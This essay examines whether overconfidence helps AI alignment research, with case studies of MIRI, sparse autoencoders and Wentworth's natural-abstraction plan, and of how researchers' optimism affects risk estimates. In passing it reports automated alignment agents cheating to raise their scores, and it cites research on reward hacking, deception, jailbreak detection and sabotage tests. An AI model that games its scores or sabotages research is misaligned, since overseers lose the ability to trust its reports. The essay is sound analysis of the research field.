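Selection like this can shift a field toward easy problems even if nobody changes their mind about which problems are important. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 30% of those working on hard problems and 80% of those working on easy ones continue. After three years, about one person is left on the hard problems and 26 on the easy ones.

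Wentworth also thinks individual researchers flinch from the hardest questions. In another of his examples, Carol realizes that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to solve the problem without trusting the sensors. Seeing nowhere to start, she goes back to something easier and justifies the choice afterwards.

Alice left because she judged her chances accurately, which seems to support the argument for overconfidence, but Wentworth doesn't suggest that she should have been more hopeful. He says that someone in her position might just keep going until she burned out. He wants to recruit people who can make progress, with roughly the technical skills of a physics postdoc, and let them form a community mostly separate from the current field. If anyone in his story is overconfident, it is Bob, whose small results encourage him to think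 well of his work. When only popular topics offer that kind of encouragement, overconfidence may add to the crowding it is supposed to prevent.

Some commenters on Wentworth's post thought he was overconfident himself. One pointed out that specialists had once similarly dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that made no progress on real understanding. Wentworth granted that interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as he expected it to have. With so little feedback, it is hard for either side to show that the other is wrong.

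In an essay on productive mistakes, Adam Shimi takes a similarly low view of current proposals but is more hopeful about them. Copernicus's system at first predicted the positions of the planets less well than Ptolemy's, and many attempts to unify mechanics and electromagnetism failed before Einstein succeeded. Shimi thinks researchers make progress by uncovering evidence that others have overlooked, and since nobody is good at finding every kind, a field needs people with different approaches. On this view, the work on eliciting latent knowledge was valuable partly because it pushed others to solve the problem or explain why they couldn't.

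Under Shimi's standard, researchers don't have to believe in their proposals, as long as other people can correct them and keep the parts that work. But it is easier to tell whether a proposal has started a discussion than whether it has brought a solution closer, so the standard could reward people like Bob. One commenter added that historians remember unpromising ideas that turned out to solve some problem, whereas alignment researchers have to solve a particular one.

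### Can experts tell which research is good?

When experiments don't settle a question, researchers must rely more on one another's judgment. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, considers where that judgment is likely to be good. Some projects have a number to improve, such as a model's rate of sycophancy. In others, including much of interpretability, people can test a disputed interpretation with another experiment, as in ordinary experimental science. In the rest, which Carlsmith calls conceptual research, people can only think and argue. His examples include identifying new threats and assessing overall plans for safety.

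Carlsmith thinks people have judged experimental science fairly well and conceptual work poorly. He expects safe superintelligence to require some conceptual work, but is cautiously optimistic that experiments could get the field to AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers. Conceptual questions can also become testable as AI improves, which has happened with some ideas about deceptive models. Researchers therefore have a good reason to keep an untestable agenda going for a while, and they can do so without overrating it.

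Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how well people and AI models judge alignment research. They had an AI model write 135 proposals for experimental projects and asked ten safety researchers to score them, four to each proposal. Before any discussion, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a colleague agreed only 53% of the time, which is about chance. After the researchers discussed their scores in pairs, their strongly confident judgments matched those of people outside the pair 68% of the time, but Baig and colleagues report that agreement across all judgments was still no better than chance.

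The final benchmark includes only pairs of proposals to which a strongly confident researcher had given clearly different scores, 92 pairs in all. Other experts would agree with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time. Nearly all the others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

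The 77% figure overstates how often experts usually agree, because Baig and colleagues left out the pairs on which researchers were least likely to agree. It also measures only agreement, and experts can agree on a project that later fails. But a reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and they might have agreed more with more time.

If experts disagree this much about whole agendas too, calibrated researchers may not all pursue the same one, because they won't agree on which is best. That would weaken premise 2 for alignment. Such disagreement would also make overconfidence harder to correct, since a researcher could easily find a respected colleague who shared her opinion.

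AI reviewers can be too generous as well as inaccurate. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3, an older open model, identified as weak only 5.4% of the machine-learning proposals that experts considered weak. A more aggressive prompt raised this to 56%, but the model then also rejected about a quarter of the good proposals.

### Can AI agents do the exploring?

Committed researchers are useful partly because testing an unlikely idea takes a lot of time. AI agents can now test some ideas with very little human time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five agents ten problems, including sycophancy and deception. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small model, shared its score with the others and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods closed part of the gap to a perfect score,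 ranging from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people measure success.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because they tried about 150 methods per problem while the humans couldn't revise theirs. But five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, not counting the computers used for training, while one researcher working for eight hours at $150 an hour cost $1,200. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

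An earlier project had similar success with a more open problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that 800 hours of the agents' work cost about $18,000 and closed 97% of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers.

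Problems like these give quick feedback, so nobody has to believe in a method for years to get it tested, and overconfidence was least likely to help. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to check, and that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make every test slower.

The agents didn't explore very widely either. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one technique from the literature, and on power seeking, 95% relied on another. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the agents did at least as well on the scores they were trying to improve. In a separate audit, the novel method was much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. This suggests that a simple rule can make agents more adventurous, and we don't need to appeal to beliefs about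 the odds to explain it.

People also have to understand what the agents have done. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs at Arcadia Impact that each produced a couple of hundred sets of jargon-filled changes. Researchers who looked through the logs often came away with mistaken impressions, and the agents sometimes cheated to raise their scores. A reviewer who already believes in an agenda could easily find support for it in such a record. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay noted that a person can usually check a gap that an AI system points out in an argument, but can't easily check its assurance that nothing is missing.

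If AI agents do become good at conceptual research, they would weaken the argument that people need false hopes to do their best work. A funder could assign a hundred agents to an agenda with a 5% chance of success, and none of them would need to think the chance was higher. Someone would still have to choose the agenda and decide when to stop, and Bowkis and colleagues say these decisions are among the hardest parts of alignment research to check.

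## Champions: how AI alignment agendas persist and end

For now, people decide which alignment agendas to pursue and when to stop, and often only one or two people decide. A champion is a researcher whose personal commitment keeps a program staffed and funded. The recent histories of three agendas don't fit well with the idea that overconfidence helps alignment research. If it does, we might expect to find champions who held on to neglected ideas because they overrated them. In two of the agendas, the leading champions announced within about three years that they had changed their minds. In the third, the champion is still working, and he is the only one who published odds.

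### MIRI's search for new foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, was one of the first organizations to work on alignment. Its best-known agenda, agent foundations, is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions in a world that contains the system itself. In 2017 MIRI began a second, more practical project. Today's AI systems are neural networks, and nobody designs the reasoning they learn. MIRI hoped to find another way to build capable AI, so that people could understand and align it from the start.

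In December 2019, MIRI reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. A year later, according to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. He also thought that alignment research had to be ready before people build the first human-level AI systems, so slow progress was a reason to stop even if the theory was sound.

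Funders didn't force this decision. They had given MIRI about $6.4 million that year, and it felt secure enough not to hold a winter fundraiser. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others began exploring new ideas.

The failure doesn't show that Soares and Yudkowsky had been overconfident. The update says only that they had "various reasons to hope this could work, despite the obvious difficulties", which could describe a credence of 5% or 50%.

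Because MIRI kept most of this research private, outsiders couldn't judge the project. In Assaad's simulations, groups that exchanged only "yes" or "no" did worse than groups that shared their results, and MIRI had given the rest of the field something close to a bare "no". At least one reader took the announcement to mean that MIRI was also giving up agent foundations, its older kind of research, but that work continued. MIRI's public work in 2020 included Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its environment, and infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy's theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among one's hypotheses.

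MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced a larger change, with public communication and policy now the top priority. MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI. That December, a member of MIRI's communications team wrote that some alignment research continued, "though much less than before". A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* wondered whether staff could adapt to the new strategy if MIRI had recruited them partly for their "optimism about solving alignment". An organization that hires people for their belief in an agenda may find it harder to leave that agenda.

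### The rise and demotion of sparse autoencoders

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a larger field than agent foundations, try to work out how neural networks compute their answers. Early researchers studied individual units, or neurons. Some neurons were hard to interpret, such as one in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and three concepts. Concept A sets the neurons to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87). If only one concept is present at a time, the two neurons' values together identify it. But the first neuron reacts to all three, so someone who studied only that neuron would find it confusing.

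A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to recover the separate concepts. It learns a long list of "features", which ideally would correspond to A, B and C, and represents the first network's activity as a sum of a few of them. In 2022, Anthropic had reported a different remedy, a network design that made more of the neurons themselves understandable. In 2023, Anthropic researchers found that SAE features from a small language model were much easier to interpret than its neurons, and the company said that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models seemed to be engineering rather than science.

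That was a confident statement, and many people joined the field. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda, says it grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Nanda, one of the field's founders, leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which released a large collection of SAEs for others to use.

In 2025 the same team reported that SAEs had done badly in a practical test. Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so it is hard to check directly whether an SAE has found them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious tasks later, they should already be useful for something. They tested SAEs on detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They used some jailbreaks for training and kept others for the test.

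The baseline for the SAEs was a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the network's activity by a weight and adds up the results. The probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A classifier that used one SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. One that used about 20 features handled familiar kinds of prompts but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

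Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simple methods could match SAEs on several tasks. In their blog post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being fooled repeatedly by promising results that disappeared when they looked for a stronger method to compare with. They found this discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win!" They kept looking for stronger methods even though their hopes might easily have led them to stop at the first weak comparison.

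Smith and colleagues cited three other negative results and said that no single one should change anyone's mind very much. Together, though, several such results can change it a lot. Suppose a researcher gives a 60% chance to SAEs transforming the field, and each of the four negative results is 1.5 times as likely if they won't. By Bayes's rule, her credence falls to about 23%. She should perhaps count fewer results, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both the DeepMind study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues. With three, it falls to 31%.

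The DeepMind team stopped prioritizing basic research on SAEs and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. The team kept SAEs as a tool because they had helped it notice accidental formatting differences between its harmful and harmless prompts.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that even an SAE that broke a model's activity perfectly into human concepts might not beat an ordinary probe at this task. He therefore thought the DeepMind team's results counted against interpretability in general at least as much as against SAEs. Nanda replied that he had other reasons for changing his mind: SAEs had failed at other tasks, their features had flaws, and most of their successes seemed contrived. He thought that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it shouldn't be so hard to find a use for them.

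A later test gave more direct evidence that SAEs were missing most of the concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data with known true features. Three recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, most earlier studies had judged SAEs by indirect measures, such as how accurately they reconstructed a network's activity. Researchers could therefore see steady progress on these measures whether or not the SAEs were finding the right features.

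In December 2025 the DeepMind team went further. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) said that the team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on practical safety problems where it could get feedback, and called on others to do the same. A commenter objected that nobody can foresee how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years.

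SAEs have survived as a tool. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them valuable and described a new variety. But Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its main goal. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts, and now puts more of its effort into work that could improve safety within about 18 months. His reasons include recent misbehavior by AI models that needs investigating, and newer models' greater ability to reason without writing their reasoning down. Neither reason implies that the old goal is unachievable.

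### Back to single neurons

Meanwhile, other researchers had gone back to neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that he and the rest of the field misread the evidence for superposition. He and Chris Olah had found the circuit that introduced the idea, in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks those neurons were combining concepts in an ordinary way. He also retrained the old image model with modern design improvements, and nearly all the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. He estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in one open language model have one main function, where each neuron's positive and negative activity count as separate poles.

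If Cammarata is right, alignment research has had a failure much like the one in Zollman's model. A few misleading results persuaded most of a field to leave a good approach, and the mistake lasted for years because few people were then testing it. But the correction came from Cammarata rather than from a stubborn holdout. He had helped to persuade people of superposition and then changed his mind, with better tools and newer models to study. Meanwhile, a few others had kept working on neurons, and some of the newer studies use automated descriptions of neurons from 2024.

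Other recent studies partly support him. Shone and Dunlap, who worked in Anthropic's fellowship program, found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire, found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a small share matters at any moment. In the one model they used to measure this, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

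inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated that measurement on 23 models. Allowing the same rise in error, the share of neurons a model needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has about 35 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about twenty times as high. Someone who wants to follow every step of a large model's reasoning may find that number more important than the share.

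Neurons don't clearly pass the test that SAEs failed, either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons have the advantage of needing no extra training, but Nanda's question about what a method makes possible applies to them too.

Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% depends on where one sets several thresholds. The title, "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", sounds much surer. It may not show how confident he is, since public statements can be stronger than private beliefs, as an Apollo scientist told Mitroff.

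### Wentworth's Plan

John Wentworth, who criticized alignment researchers for choosing easy problems, has worked for years on the hard problem of natural abstraction. His hypothesis is that different minds learning about the same world end up with much the same concepts. If this is true, researchers might look inside an AI system, find its concept of something worth aiming at, and redirect its goal-seeking toward that. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (Wentworth, 2023) describes this as the typical path to a good outcome. People would first have to understand agency and abstraction much better than they do now.

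In 2021 Wentworth gave this plan "better than a 50/50 chance" of working before AI killed everyone, which he then expected to happen in 10 to 15 years if nobody prevented it. *The Plan − 2022 Update* (Wentworth, 2022) adds that, judging by his rate of progress, he had privately estimated that the plan would take about eight years, three for the core theory and five to put it into practice. He had lowered his published odds to allow for unpleasant surprises and the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take.

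A year later, theory was progressing faster than he had expected and practice somewhat slower. He had hoped to have efficient methods by then for calculating natural abstractions in simulated worlds. He noted that this pattern could be a sign that the theory was losing touch with reality. A commenter on *The Plan 2022 Update* reported that two people had tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a very simple simulated world of cells on a grid, and that it "basically did not work".

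Wentworth kept the theory but became less attached to the plan. In 2023 he wrote that he wasn't really trying to make it happen and was instead working on obstacles common to many possible plans. This is sensible if one is unsure which plan will work, but it also makes it harder to say what would count as failure. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth (2025) says he intends to keep working mostly on the foundations until very late, even if powerful AI arrives soon. He thinks trial and error works well in engineering only when people already understand the basics. He expects to get feedback by checking his mathematics against ordinary physical systems.

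By his private estimate, he would have finished the core theory around the end of 2024, which was probably too hopeful. We can't yet judge his public estimate, and the plan's failure alone wouldn't show that he was overconfident. Whether he was overconfident depends on the evidence he had in 2021, which people who doubt that natural abstractions exist will judge differently.

His two estimates also suggest how someone might get some of the motivation that overconfidence provides without misleading anyone. Wentworth could have planned his week around the eight-year feeling and given funders the more cautious figure, though we don't know whether he did.

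### What the field gains and loses

Champions train people who can do useful work even if the agenda fails. While MIRI was giving up its 2017 project, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, was mentoring Adam Shimi, who later wrote about productive mistakes. Buck Shlegeris, who also worked at MIRI, went on to lead Redwood Research, which did much of the work on AI control.

Newcomers who follow a champion are also likely to share a reason for joining. If twenty people choose an agenda because they trust Nanda, their choices add little information to his, and all twenty may leave when he does. Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working on the practical kind of interpretability he now recommends. Some of them may have reached the same conclusion independently, but we can't tell how many from a head count.

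Outsiders learn from a champion's decision to stay or leave, and how much they learn depends on how stubborn she is. Suppose they give an agenda a 30% chance of being sound. An open-minded champion would abandon a failing agenda 80% of the time within three years, and a sound one 20% of the time, perhaps because it was going too slowly. A stubborn champion would abandon a failing agenda 20% of the time and a sound one 2% of the time. Bayes's rule gives the outsiders' new credence:

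| | If she stays | If she leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Open-minded champion | 63% | 10% |
| Stubborn champion | 34% | 4% |

Other researchers learn almost nothing about an agenda from an overconfident champion's persistence, but they are likely to see her giving up as strong evidence against it. If she has bad luck with a sound agenda and finally gives up, she therefore discredits it more than a less confident champion would.

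Outsiders can also read too much into a departure, especially in a field with a deadline. Soares would have stopped even a sound project if it was too slow, so his decision was weaker evidence against the theory than it might seem. DeepMind's decision about SAEs was easier to interpret because the team explained its test and Marks could argue with the details. Anyone who disagreed could also download the team's SAEs and continue the work, but nobody outside MIRI could continue its private research.

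## Spillover: from faith in one agenda to complacency about AI risk

While a champion still believes in her alignment agenda, other people may use her opinion to decide whether a company should build a more powerful AI system or a government should stop it. Premise 5, that false beliefs do less harm than the spread of research does good, is most doubtful here. The harm could reach people far outside the field, as it did when Duesberg advised South Africa's government, and the mistake might take years to correct because the evidence is weak.

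### Adding up ten agendas

Suppose there are ten alignment agendas, each with a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and they succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Suppose also that each agenda's champion reports a 40% chance for their own agenda. Someone who believes all ten will calculate 1 − 0.6¹⁰, which is over 99%. She thinks there is a 0.6% chance that every agenda fails, when the real chance is about 60%. An eightfold exaggeration by each champion has led her to underestimate the danger by a factor of about a hundred.

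The agendas might also fail for shared reasons. In the middle row of this table, all ten rest on an assumption that has a 50% chance of being false. If it is false, none of them works.

| | Each agenda has a 5% chance | Each agenda has a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 99.4% |
| One shared assumption | 33% | 50% |
| All succeed or fail together | 5% | 40% |

Someone who trusts the champions and also assumes independence could therefore believe 99.4% when the truth is 5%.

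Dung and Mai (2025) looked for such shared reasons in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, comparing seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might make a technique fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The three techniques that companies could adopt most cheaply shared nearly all their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques might fail if AI systems apply their alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, but it suggests that the top row of the table is too hopeful. It also supports a variety of agendas. They argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails for unusual reasons to a more reliable one that fails for the usual reasons.

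Even a small effect on decisions can outweigh the value of an extra agenda. Suppose one of the ten independent agendas exists only because its champion overrates it. Without it, the chance that every agenda fails would be 63% instead of 60%. Suppose also that a company has a 50% chance of building a dangerous system, which will cause a catastrophe if every agenda has failed. The champion's work then lowers the overall chance of catastrophe from 31.5% to 29.9%. But if her optimism raises the chance that the company builds the system from 50% to 53%, that increase cancels the benefit. This calculation leaves out any good the system might do.

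### A researcher's view of the whole problem

A researcher who gives her own agenda a 40% chance of preventing a catastrophe can't consistently put the risk of catastrophe above 60%. If she correctly gives the other nine agendas 5% each, she will put the chance that at least one of the ten works at 62%. The real figure is 40%, because her own agenda also has only a 5% chance. She avoids this extra optimism only if she thinks the other nine are almost hopeless, in which case her total is about 40%, which is correct even though she is wrong about every agenda.

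Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, says his own research has changed his view of AI risk. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports that Bengio felt "desperate" three years earlier and that his optimism had since risen "by a big margin". His agenda, Scientist AI, aims to build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals. He is now very confident that people can build AI without hidden goals, though he admits that few researchers who worry about catastrophic risks share his view.

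Bengio may be right, so his optimism isn't necessarily overconfidence. But a method helps only if it works and companies use it. Dung and Mai think Scientist AI avoids most of the weaknesses they considered, but they expect it to be much less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future, which would give companies a strong reason not to use it. If a method has a 60% chance of working and a 20% chance of adoption, it has only a 12% chance of helping.

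Bengio's optimism hasn't made him complacent, either. He told Goldman that a technical solution wouldn't be enough, because people could misuse even a safe system. Hampson's 2026 profile, *Yoshua Bengio*, quotes his fear that the danger will grow gradually and "we never react until it's too late". A few months before the Goldman interview, Fortune (2025) reported that he considered even a 1% chance of extinction unacceptable. Someone with that standard could become much more hopeful and still want strict rules.

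Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's alignment methods, is better evidence that support for an agenda can coexist with worry. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), he recommends interpretability, scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems smarter than they are) and experiments on models deliberately made misaligned. He thinks most current models are fairly well aligned, but he remains "very worried" about future ones because researchers can still check today's models directly and haven't yet met the hardest problems.

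He keeps these judgments apart in his estimates. In early 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that training a model to predict text would by itself produce catastrophic misalignment. He gave 10–15% to a second danger, that further training would bring out a misaligned personality, and 20–25% to a third, that training on long real-world tasks would reward models for seeking power. By late 2025 he had lowered the first estimate to 1–5%, because larger models had not shown the problem. But he still found the third danger the most concerning, and thought the field had hardly encountered it. If we take the middle of each range, treat the dangers as independent and leave the last two estimates unchanged, the chance of at least one falls only from 37% to 34%, because most of the risk comes from the second and third dangers.

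Hubinger's example doesn't prove that overconfidence is harmless, because we have no reason to think he overrates the agendas he supports. His job also requires him to look for problems.

Surveys give some idea of how common his combination of views is. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers. They were most enthusiastic about interpretability and about evaluations, which test what models can and will do. But they generally didn't think current research was on track to solve alignment before human-level AI arrives, or that it covered the plausible approaches well. In a 2021 survey of safety researchers, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, the median respondent saw a 20% chance that the future would be drastically worse because people had done too little technical safety research.

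Neither survey compares researchers' confidence in their own agenda with their estimate of the total risk, and no other published survey seems to have done so. It would be easy to ask each researcher how likely her agenda is to succeed, how likely each rival is to succeed, and how likely a catastrophe is. If the researchers most confident in their own agendas also gave the lowest estimates of risk, that would be some evidence of spillover, although people who think alignment is easy would give both answers even without it.

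### What outsiders hear

Policymakers rarely see a researcher's full set of estimates. They are more likely to hear that a field has made progress, from someone with a reason to emphasize it.

*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes one such claim. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that AI models were no longer "black boxes" whose reasoning nobody can see, because "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". Neel Nanda replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had told the US Senate the same thing, admitted under pressure that it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement, said he hadn't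 proofread it. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares knew, nobody had corrected the record with either government.

It isn't clear that interpretability researchers' optimism had much to do with this. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and had its own reasons to argue against regulation. Nanda, one of the field's best-known champions, rejected the claim, which shows that a researcher can believe in an agenda and still object when others exaggerate its results. But the objection may never reach the people who heard the exaggeration.

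### Which view a company prefers

Companies can also choose which researchers to believe. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth imagines Sam, the chief executive of an AI company, who wants to win the race to human-level AI but also needs a safety strategy. He consults two prominent thinkers. Eliezer's theory implies that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing, while Paul's could, on a strained reading, justify racing in some circumstances. Sam adopts Paul's theory, and his company's version ends up more favorable to racing than Paul's own. Wentworth calls the story hypothetical, but the names plainly point to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Paul Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI. Wentworth offers no evidence about what Altman actually thought.

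If Wentworth is right, overconfident researchers can do harm even when most of the field disagrees with them. A company that wants reassurance needs only one respected person who sincerely offers it, and a field that encourages overconfidence will have more such people.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argues that the incentives of the leading AI companies heavily influence the general mood about how hard alignment is and how well it is going, because by his estimate these companies employ more than half of the field's talent. This too is one person's impression. Hubinger works for such a company and wrote his warning for its staff before publishing a version of it.

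Former OpenAI staff have described ways a company might influence what outsiders read. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former employee on the "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers, mostly for how they would look. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former OpenAI researcher also said that claims about how good AI will be faced "a much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides.

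A filter like this can mislead people even if every researcher is calibrated. Suppose a company completes six studies that each favor safety by 2 to 1 and six that each favor danger by 2 to 1. A reader who starts out 50% confident that the company's models are safe should still be at 50% after seeing all twelve. If the company publishes all the reassuring studies but only three of the worrying ones, she will end up at 89%.

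Companies don't always sound reassuring, however. Transformer reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Someone can believe that and keep building because they think a less careful company would otherwise get there first. A company that reasons this way may not need anyone's false optimism to continue.

### Keeping enthusiasm out of risk estimates

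The simplest remedy is to let champions argue for their agendas but have other people estimate the odds. In the ten-agenda example, suppose each champion gives her own agenda a 40% chance of success and correctly gives the other nine 5% each. Averaging everyone's estimates gives each agenda 8.5%, which makes the chance that at least one succeeds appear to be 59%. Leaving out each champion's estimate for her own agenda gives the correct figure, 40%. But rivals may be too harsh, and if they gave one another's agendas only 2% each, the same method would give 18%.

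A company can also make it somebody's job to find flaws. Hubinger (2024) explains in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* that Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks now requires internal review. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that the risk of misalignment in the models it had already released was "very low but not fully negligible". That is consistent with Hubinger's worries, which are mostly about future models, but a reader could easily take the low estimate for released models as reassurance about later ones.

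Internal reviewers still work for the company they review, which is why Bengio wants independent third parties to examine companies' safety methods. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested three Anthropic models in simulations where the model worked as a research assistant at an AI company and could sabotage the research. AISI has no product to sell, but it ran the tests with Anthropic, and one of the models hadn't been released yet. Assessors who need a company's permission to access its models have some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

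Outside assessors can also be biased toward alarm. Transformer quotes researchers who compared studies of AI "scheming" with research on ape language from fifty years ago. They warned that people worried about AI may read too much into signs of rogue behavior. Someone whose agenda is to study dangerous models has a reason to overrate the danger, so faith in an agenda can make a person either complacent or too pessimistic.

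### Problems that leaders don't see

Even a correct estimate may not help if decision-makers consider only some of the problems. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't deploy a system until the problem seems solved. They may deploy a system while an illegible problem remains open, because they don't recognize or understand the problem.

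Dai argues that solving legible problems can therefore be useless or even harmful. Suppose researchers need five years to solve a legible problem and eight to solve an illegible one. If a company deploys its system once the legible problem is solved, it will deploy three years too early. If researchers solve the legible problem two years faster, it will deploy five years too early. But if they persuade the company that the illegible problem is real, it will wait eight years. Dai thinks making a problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

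In Dai's account, leaders go ahead once a legible problem *appears* solved, even if it isn't. A champion who overrates her solution to such a problem could therefore remove their reason for waiting before the problem is solved. A champion who overrates her work on an illegible problem is less dangerous, because leaders weren't waiting for her results. Premise 5 is therefore more plausible for obscure agendas than for famous ones, and obscure agendas are also the most likely to need a stubborn supporter.

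Some readers disagreed with Dai. One worried less about false confidence than about solutions to legible problems that make the illegible ones worse. The main example was training models on human feedback. Another doubted that leaders would stop even for a problem they understood. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company.

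A champion's false optimism does little harm by reassuring leaders who would go ahead whatever researchers told them. In the earlier example, the company would still have a 50% chance of building the system, and her work would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1.6 points. Her optimism does the most harm when leaders are cautious enough to listen to her.
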